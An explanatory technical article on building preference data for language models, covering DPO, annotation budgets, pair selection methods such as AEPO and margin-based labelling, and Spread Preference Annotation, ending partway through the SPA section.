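# Building preference data for language models: spread preference annotation, rejection sampling and curated mixtures

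## What preference data is and how a model learns from it

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually train it on example responses to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces an SFT model. Preference training comes next and uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, with the better one marked as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response.

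Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons are still expensive: he estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and he expects a team to discard more of the data from early batches than from late ones. Much of the work on building preference data aims to avoid this cost.

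### A preference pair and its possible judges

Lambert gives an example in which the reason for the choice is plain:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a short goldfish poem in which every sentence begins with g |
| Chosen response | "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow." (and so on) |
| Rejected response | "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" (and so on) |

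Both poems came from one model, GPT-4.5-Preview. Lambert included the instruction about the letter g in only one of the two requests, so nobody had to judge which poem was better. Answers to mathematics problems can also be labeled this way when they are checkable. Labeling is harder without such a constraint. When Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, both poems were competent and no fact would decide between them, so a label would record taste. A preference label means that a response is better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

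The judge is the person or model that decides which response is better. Human judges often use a five-point or eight-point scale, which training code later reduces to a win or loss. The judge can also be a reward model (a separate model that scores responses), a language model prompted for a verdict, or the policy, which is the usual name for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue for using the policy and criticize the other two substitutes for people. They argue that a prompted language model imitates human preferences well only if it is large and already well aligned, and that a reward model needs many human preferences to train on and may score responses inaccurately when they differ from its training data.

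### From comparisons to rewards

People disagree about which response is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers, and two of them agreed about 81% of the time even after the researchers set ties aside. The standard treatment therefore makes preference a matter of probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets

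$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of picking the first. The chance rises to 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

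Giving each response a single score is a simplification, because it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns that measured preferences may well not fit a single order. The model also cannot distinguish disagreement between two groups of people from noise within one group.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen and $y_l$ for the rejected response, the loss on one pair is

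$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen poem 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17. Trained reward models are useful but fallible. The reward model in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) picked the human choice in 73% of held-out pairs for summarisation and 70% for assistant dialogue.

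### Maximising reward without drifting too far

Given a reward, one could push the policy towards whatever scores highest. That invites trouble, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

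The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also keeps responses varied, because without it the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

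The objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by $Z(x)$, its sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's reward.

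A prompt with only three possible responses shows the effect of $\beta$:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal, β = 5 | Optimal, β = 1 | Optimal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

$Z(x)$ can't be computed for a real model because there are far too many possible responses. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy.

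### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. Call $\ell(y) = \log\big[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ the log-ratio of a response, and write $\ell^*$ for the log-ratio under the optimal policy. Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

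The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses of a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, so it cancels. What remains, $\beta\,\ell(y)$, is the implicit reward: the score that a policy gives a response merely by having become more or less likely than the reference model to write it. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

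$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $\ell_\theta$ for the log-ratio under the policy in training.

This example uses the goldfish pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented log-probabilities. The reference model gives the chosen poem a log-probability of −45 and the rejected poem −38. After some training, the policy gives them −42 and −39, so the log-ratios are +3 and −1. Multiplying these by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.1, which differ by 0.4. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4)$, or about 0.51. The table compares this state of the policy with three others.

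| State of the policy | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Gap in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy equals reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +3 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Both down, rejected further | −2 | −6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Wrong direction | −1 | +3 | −0.4 | 0.91 |

The policy in the second row still gives the rejected poem a higher log-probability than the chosen one (−39 against −42). DPO rewards the change relative to the reference model, regardless of which response ends up more likely. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is weighted by $\sigma$ of minus the gap, which is 0.40 in the second row and 0.60 in the last, so pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly get the most weight.

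The third row has the same loss as the second, although the chosen poem has become less likely. Lambert writes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected text's faster than the chosen text's, and the lost probability goes to texts that appear in no pair. It is unclear whether this does harm, but it is one reason to care which texts the pairs contain.

### On-policy and off-policy data

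*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs whose responses come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy data comes from other models, people or older public datasets. Lambert observes that in reinforcement learning "on-policy" implies samples from the very latest version of the policy, while people who build preference data often mean only that the responses come from the same family of models.

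The DPO formula does not fix the source of the responses, since the link between rewards and policy holds for any pair. The source matters when estimating the policy from a limited number of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and then labelling them. For public datasets whose SFT model is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen responses to lessen the mismatch. Liu and colleagues argue that because the aim is to estimate $\pi^*$, the pairs should come from $\pi^*$, and even samples from the SFT model fall short of that.

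If training raises a response's probability tenfold, its implicit reward rises by $2.3\beta$, whatever the starting probability. Users would notice a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, but would see almost no change from a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001. Training on pairs full of text that the model would hardly ever write can therefore lower the loss with little effect on what users see.

Repeated sampling also has theoretical support. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), if each batch of fresh pairs is large enough, every update brings the policy to a region around the target where its own samples cover the target better, which guarantees a smaller error at the next update.

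Fully online methods add cost because they need a judge available throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests instead sampling and labeling one on-policy batch before training starts, then mixing it with existing off-policy pairs. The order of the data may also matter. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers seldom train on on-policy data first and off-policy data second, because training would then end on off-policy data, and on-policy sampling is meant to reduce the mismatch between that data and the model.

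According to a rival idea, Delta Learning, the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters (Qwen 3 32B) and rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Neither was the model being trained. The arithmetic above does not rule out this approach, because a model uses one set of parameters for every response, so what it learns from other models' text can carry over to its own. How much carries over has to be determined by experiment.

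### How researchers score the trained models

Those experiments mostly use two benchmarks, both with a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, and the win rate is its average probability of choosing the tested model's answer.

Raw win rates depend strongly on answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only the instruction about detail. The model's win rate was 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the sum of a model term, an instruction difficulty term and a term for the difference in length between the two answers. Setting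 the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to −1.5 and longer answers add 0.6, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.9)$, or 29%, with the length term and $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 18%, without it.

With this correction, the baseline's spread narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The correction also changed rankings. One Mistral model from the company Snorkel was trained with DPO and used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. Its answers were almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, and it had the higher raw win rate, 34.9% to 29.0%. After the correction it trailed, 30.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value of 0.07 leaves some doubt about the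 gain. The instructions are also fairly simple and all in English.

MT-Bench scores a model without comparing it to a baseline. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the result is the average.

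The argument for using such judges is that they usually agree with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human verdicts 85% of the time when ties were excluded, slightly more often than people matched each other. Agreement was near 100% when one model was much better than the other and about 70% when the two were close. Two ways of building data often produce models that are close, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one is better. When GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It also marked wrong answers to math problems as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. These figures describe the judges of 2023, but much preference data is labeled by models of the same kind, and training on it may teach a policy the judge's biases along with anything useful.

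### Three routes to preference pairs

"Spread" can refer to two ways of getting more from a small number of preference judgements. A team can spread a fixed annotation budget over several candidate responses to each prompt, and must then decide which ones to compare. Spread Preference Annotation, by Kim and colleagues, spreads the preferences themselves. The policy learns from a small labelled set, the seed data, and then labels its own responses to new prompts by their implicit rewards. In the main experiment, the seed data was 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of the dataset they came from.

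Another route is to sample many responses from the model and select among them with a reward model. The term for this, "rejection sampling", has two senses. Most language-model papers use it for best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Lambert also uses it to cover fine-tuning on the selected responses. In statistics, it means accepting each sample with a certain probability so that the accepted samples follow a target distribution. Liu and colleagues use this procedure to imitate draws from $\pi^*$. Both senses of "rejection" differ from the one in "rejected response", which refers to the less preferred response in a preference pair. That response may be a sample that the procedure accepted, and a sample that the procedure discards may never enter a pair.

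Curated mixtures combine existing preference pairs from several public datasets. Their builders filter out weak or duplicate material and balance the kinds of task. Reusing pairs avoids most of the sampling and labelling, but the responses are largely off-policy, and the labels come from judges the builders did not choose.

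## Judging several responses per prompt on a limited budget

Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 comparisons. It can sample two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and have a judge pick the better one. Or it can sample K responses to each prompt and get several preference pairs from it, but then the same money covers fewer prompts. The better plan depends on how many judgements K responses require and how much the extra pairs add to training.

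### How K responses become pairs

Judging every pair among K responses takes K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Each comparison gives one preference pair. The verdicts can form a cycle, in which case no single ranking agrees with all of them.

A full ranking rules out such cycles. The judge puts the K responses in order, which implies a verdict on every pair. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences to follow instructions, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Sorting takes fewer comparisons than there are pairs, because a judge who prefers A to B and B to C need not compare A with C. Sorting four responses takes at most 5 comparisons, and sorting nine takes at most 19.

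A knockout tournament finds the best of K responses in K−1 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one response. Finding the worst as well requires a second bracket among the first-round losers, which brings the total to 3K/2 − 2 comparisons for even K, or 4 for four responses and 10 for eight. Stopping after the first round takes only K/2 comparisons and gives K/2 pairs that share no responses. Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model as the judge, tried both the first round alone and the whole tournament.

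The judge can also score each response separately, which takes K judgements for K responses. Any two responses with different scores then form a pair. This suits reward models, which already output a number, better than human judges, who often give tied scores on a coarse scale and whose standards may shift over a day's work.

The table shows what 1,000 judgements yield with four responses per prompt. The pair counts include pairs implied by other judgements. In a tournament of four, for example, the winner beat the other finalist, which had beaten a third response, so the winner also ranks above that third response.

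| Scheme | Judgements at K = 4 | Judgements at K = 8 | Prompts covered at K = 4 | Pairs obtained at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 28 | 166 | 996 |
| Full ranking by sorting | up to 5 | up to 16 | 200 or more | 1,200 or more |
| Tournament | 3 | 7 | 333 | 1,332 |
| First round only | 2 | 4 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Separate scores | 4 | 8 | 250 | up to 1,500 |
| Two responses, one pair per prompt | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

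### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

The last column makes the multi-response schemes look better than they are. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no answers (the base-2 logarithm of 24), although it yields six pairs. For nine responses, the figures are 18.5 answers and 36 pairs. If the judge is consistent, comparing all pairs for 166 prompts therefore gives the team no more information than about 760 independent comparisons, although the team pays for 996.

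A single mistake can also affect several pairs, because each response appears in K−1 of them. If a judge overlooks a factual error and ranks the worst of four responses first, three of the six pairs will be wrong. With nine responses, the same mistake would make eight of 36 pairs wrong, while with one pair per prompt it would make only one wrong. All pairs from a ranking also share a prompt and usually a judge, so a judge who misreads the prompt may get every pair wrong.

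The overlap also affects training. OpenAI's researchers found that when they shuffled the InstructGPT pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared several times. They instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together, as one item in a training batch. If DPO trains on every pair from the ranking A > B > C > D, response A is always chosen and D is always rejected, but B is chosen twice and rejected once, and C is chosen once and rejected twice. Much of the training on B and C therefore pushes in opposite directions.

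### What a judgement costs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid $0.0011 per preference label with GPT-4o as the judge, at February 2025 prices. For human labels, they cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who paid $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud's annotation service. At these rates, 1,000 comparisons cost $1.10 with GPT-4o and $670 with human annotators, about 600 times as much. Lambert expects teams to discard much of their early data, which would raise the cost per usable human label.

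A later paper, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026), assumes similar prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human annotation and about $0.001 for a synthetic one. Both figures come from earlier papers, so the agreement is not evidence that prices have held steady, and the human range also covers written demonstrations. Wang, Verma and colleagues measured the cost of training compute themselves, and it was between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A human label costs thousands of times as much as training on it, while a machine label can cost only about four times as much.

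Preference comparisons and demonstrations usually have to be funded from the same budget. Raghavendra and colleagues ran over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models below 10 billion parameters, dividing up to 20,000 training examples between SFT and preference data. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, increasing the share of preference data helped. On summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Dropping SFT altogether hurt performance, especially in mathematics, where the base model often answered without any working. The exact split may matter less than these results suggest. When Wang and colleagues accepted any result within 10% of the best, the acceptable range for most tasks covered 55% to 75% of the possible splits.

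### More prompts or more responses

The theoretical case for more prompts comes from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They bound the error in estimating how well a policy scores when one has only $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses to each. The part of the bound that comes from sampling is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

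The first term depends only on the number of prompts, and the second only on the total number of responses. If every response costs the same and the budget is 1,000 responses, the second term is 0.032 however the team divides them. The first term is 0.032 with 1,000 prompts and one response each, but 0.063 with 250 prompts and four responses each. Moving from one response per prompt to four therefore raises the sum from 0.063 to 0.095. One response per prompt is best because a team learns nothing about the prompts it left out by judging more responses to the ones it chose.

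The answer changes if a new prompt is expensive in itself. A language model must process the prompt before it generates anything, and further responses can reuse that work. Writing $c_{\text{prefill}}$ for the cost of processing the prompt and $c_{\text{decode}}$ for the cost of generating one response, Tang and colleagues derive

$$K^* = \max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_{\text{prefill}}}{c_{\text{decode}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

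If the prompt costs eight times as much as a response, four responses per prompt are best. At a ratio of 27 the best number is nine. A refined version takes account of where the variation lies:

$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prefill}}}{c_{\text{decode}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance between prompts. With the same cost ratio of eight, the rule gives four responses per prompt if $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is twice $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, and two if it is half.

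Human judging also involves some fixed work per prompt. Someone who compares summaries of a long report has to read the report only once, which favors more summaries per report. But this is an analogy, and Tang and colleagues say they derive no rule for the number of preference labels. Their formula covers responses that an existing reward model scores, which requires only one response per prompt, whereas a comparison requires two. They also minimize an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be smallest at a different value.

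Training experiments give a more direct answer. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested West-of-N, which scores all N responses to a prompt and pairs the highest with the lowest. They held the total number of scores fixed, so doubling the responses per prompt halved the number of prompts. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral by DPO on the resulting pairs. The table gives its win rate against the SFT model it started from, as judged by the reward model Eurus. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions, and the Helpfulness and Harmlessness data come from Anthropic.

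| Responses scored per prompt | Share of prompts used | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% | – | – |

Four responses did slightly better than two on all three datasets, though on AlpacaFarm the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Eight responses helped on Helpfulness but hurt badly on Harmlessness. After seeing the results, Jinnai and Honda guessed that a model can learn helpfulness from a few excellent examples but needs a wide range of situations to learn what to avoid. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer prompts, because the best and worst of eight responses usually differ more in quality than two random ones. Each prompt contributed only one pair, so the four-response model trained on half as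 many pairs as the two-response model and still did as well.

Extra responses per prompt seem to improve test sets for reward models, at least in some uses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately flipped labels. They used each in turn as the "gold" model, whose scores defined true quality, and measured how well the other models' accuracy on a test set predicted the gold scores of policies optimized against them. Using five responses per prompt instead of two, with no limit on the annotation budget, raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 when the policy was optimized by best-of-N, and from 0.642 to 0.671 when it was optimized by PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm).

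To compare at equal cost, Wen and colleagues fixed the number of pairwise comparisons and simulated an annotator who uses them to sort the responses, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Extra responses per prompt still helped under best-of-N, but with a small budget the benefit shrank quickly as their number grew. They gave no significant advantage under PPO. The results probably differ because best-of-N uses a reward model to order several responses to one prompt, which is what such a test measures. The West-of-N results are more relevant to building preference pairs, because these experiments did not concern training data and used no human judgements. The West-of-N results support trying about four responses per prompt and give little reason to go much higher when each judgement costs the same.

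### Choosing which responses to judge

Sampling a response from an open model usually costs far less than having a person judge it. A team can therefore sample many responses and pay for judgements of only a few. Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), the method that Jinnai and Honda propose, works in this way:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt, up to 128 in their experiments.
2. Convert each response to a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and measure the similarity $u$ of every two responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
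3. Select the k responses that together are most typical of the sample and least like each other. The experiments use k = 2.
4. Have the judge assess only those k, and make the best one the chosen response and the worst one the rejected response.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO.

Step 3 maximizes the sum of two quantities. The first is how typical each selected response is, measured by $m(y)$, the sum of its similarities to all the other samples divided by N. The other is a diversity term with weight λ. When k = 2, the score of a candidate pair $a, b$ simplifies to

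$$m(a) + m(b) - \lambda\, u(a,b).$$

Jinnai and Honda use typicality as a proxy for quality. Translation and summarization systems have long used the same idea, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. An output that resembles most others is less likely to be a one-off error. The proxy fails when the model usually gets a question wrong, because the typical answer is then wrong.

Take five invented replies to a question about removing a coffee stain. A, B and C all recommend vinegar, and their similarity to each other is 0.9. D recommends baking soda and has a similarity of 0.5 to each of those three. E talks about brewing coffee and has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. Typicality is then 0.48 for A, B and C, 0.32 for D and 0.08 for E. The candidate pairs score as follows:

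| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both vinegar) | **0.96** | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| A and D (vinegar, baking soda) | 0.80 | **0.55** | 0.30 |
| A and E (vinegar, off topic) | 0.56 | 0.51 | **0.46** |
| D and E (baking soda, off topic) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Without the diversity term, the method has the judge compare two nearly identical answers. With λ at 0.5, the judge compares two real alternatives. With λ at 1, the method picks the stray answer, which any judge would reject immediately. The best λ depends on how the similarities are distributed, so a team has to tune it.

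The experiments confirm the danger of near-duplicates. On AlpacaFarm, AEPO with λ = 0 reached a win rate of 55.3%, below the 57.1% from random pairs. Setting λ to 0.5, 1 or 2 gave win rates between 59.8% and 60.3%. The next table compares λ = 1 with the alternatives, again with Eurus as the judge.

| Training data | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair per prompt | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
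| Best West-of-N result at the same labeling budget | 58.2% | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| West-of-N with all 128 responses judged (64 times the labels) | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

With the same annotation budget, AEPO has a clear lead on AlpacaFarm and Harmlessness, but on Helpfulness it is barely ahead of random pairs and behind West-of-N. When a second reward model, PairRM, scored the Helpfulness results, AEPO was below random pairs (59.5% to 60.7%). Jinnai and Honda also used Mistral's responses to train Dolly, a different model with 3 billion parameters. AEPO did better than random pairs when scored with Eurus (54.0% to 52.0%), but there was almost no difference when scored with PairRM (53.9% to 54.1%).

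Jinnai and Honda designed AEPO for human annotators, because human preferences vary more than a single model's judgements. In the experiments, however, a reward model supplied all the labels, and other reward models evaluated the results. If a machine score costs about as much as a machine comparison, scoring all 128 responses (the last row of the table) costs roughly $0.14 per prompt. That is less than a single human comparison, and on AlpacaFarm it gave a much better model. AEPO therefore makes sense when a team specifically needs human judgements, since a team with a cheap machine judge can score every response.

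### Choosing which pairs to judge

AEPO does not use what the policy has already learned about preferences. A policy with some DPO training assigns an implicit reward to every response. The difference between two responses' rewards, called the margin, indicates which one the policy prefers and how strongly. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses this margin to decide which pairs to label.

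The argument for labeling pairs with small margins is that the policy is less certain which response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.2 means that the policy gives one response a 55% chance of being better, so by its own estimate the label provides 0.99 bits of information on average. At a margin of 3, the chance is 95% and the expected information is only 0.28 bits. DPO also gives a label that confirms the prediction a weight of 0.45 at the smaller margin but only 0.05 at the larger one, where training on the pair hardly changes the model.

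Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and a first round of DPO on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but they used PairRM, in place of human annotators, to judge only one pair per prompt. That pair was the one with the smallest margin, the one with the largest, or the first two responses.

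On AlpacaEval 2.0, choosing pairs with small margins worked better than choosing at random, and choosing pairs with large margins worked worse, whether the evaluator was PairRM or GPT-4. A related test kept a random pair for each prompt and varied which prompts to include. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse, so paying for more labels can reduce quality.

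The uncertainty argument holds only partly, because the margins were weak predictors of the judge's verdicts. When Yang and colleagues took the largest-margin pair for each prompt, the policy's prediction agreed with PairRM 63% of the time, compared with 55% for the smallest-margin pairs. The policy still has much to learn from its most confident pairs, since it disagreed with the judge on over a third of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on large margins makes the model overfit to its existing preferences.

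The result might be weaker with human judges. PairRM uses the same compute to judge any pair, however close. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some real pairs are harder to judge than others and that their cost estimate ignores this. Some pairs with a small margin will be close in quality, while others may have a small margin only because the policy failed to distinguish the responses. Zheng and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 agree less often on close cases, so a team using human judges would pay for slow and noisy labels on those pairs.

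Researchers also disagree about which margins to prefer. According to Yang and colleagues, an active-learning method by Muldrew and colleagues (2024) makes the opposite choice and labels pairs with large margins, on the idea that these change the model's weights more. That method starts from a model with no preference training and very few labels, so the best rule may depend on how much the policy has already learned. Random choice beat both labeling the largest margins and AEPO without its diversity term.

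Yang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of sampling, labeling and training three times. In each round they selected the pair with the smallest margin for every prompt, then sent the half of those pairs with the smallest margins to the judge. The model improved in all three rounds, whereas with random selection it improved for a round or two and then declined.

They also varied how many prompts each round received, with 30,000 in total. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

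| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | PairRM as evaluator | GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the budget in early rounds, arguing that a better early policy produces better responses to label later. Their results support only part of this advice. Saving half of the prompts for the last round gave the lowest score with both evaluators. But the front-loaded plan scored 0.38 points higher than the even one with GPT-4 as the evaluator and 0.16 points lower with PairRM, and these gaps are too small to decide between the two plans.

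## How Spread Preference Annotation labels a model's own responses

With Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), a team pays a judge to label only the seed data, because the policy itself labels every later pair. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first described the method as Selfee in *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, then presented it as SPA at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

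### The algorithm

SPA needs an SFT model, a small set of labelled pairs and several batches of prompts without responses. It has five steps:

1. Train the SFT model by DPO on the seed data. This gives the first policy, $\pi_0$.
2. Sample two responses from the latest policy to each prompt in a new batch.
3. Compute the implicit reward of both responses, with the SFT model as the reference. The response with the higher reward becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one.
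4. Train the latest policy by DPO on these pairs, softening the labels that look doubtful. The reference model for this training is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with prompts that no earlier round has used.

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model and took all their data from UltraFeedback. They used the dataset's own responses and labels for the seed pairs, but only its prompts for the later rounds.

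| Stage | Data | Passes over the data | Training steps (32 pairs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2,000 labelled pairs | 3 | about 188 |
| Round 1 | 8,000 prompts | 1 | 250 |
| Round 2 | 20,000 prompts | 1 | 625 |
| Round 3 | 30,000 prompts | 1 | about 938 |

Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so SPA spread a sample of GPT-4's preferences in this experiment. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, followed the same labeling protocol when they had GPT-4 label new responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

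Kim and colleagues capped each sampled response at 300 tokens (words or word fragments) because DPO tends to make responses longer. Sampling, labelling and training took five to six hours per 10,000 prompts on four A6000 graphics processors. At that rate, the 58,000 prompts in the three rounds would take 29 to 35 hours.

### Reading a label from the implicit reward

Write $\pi_{i-1}$ for the policy at the start of round $i$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for the SFT model. The policy's preference between two sampled responses is

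$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

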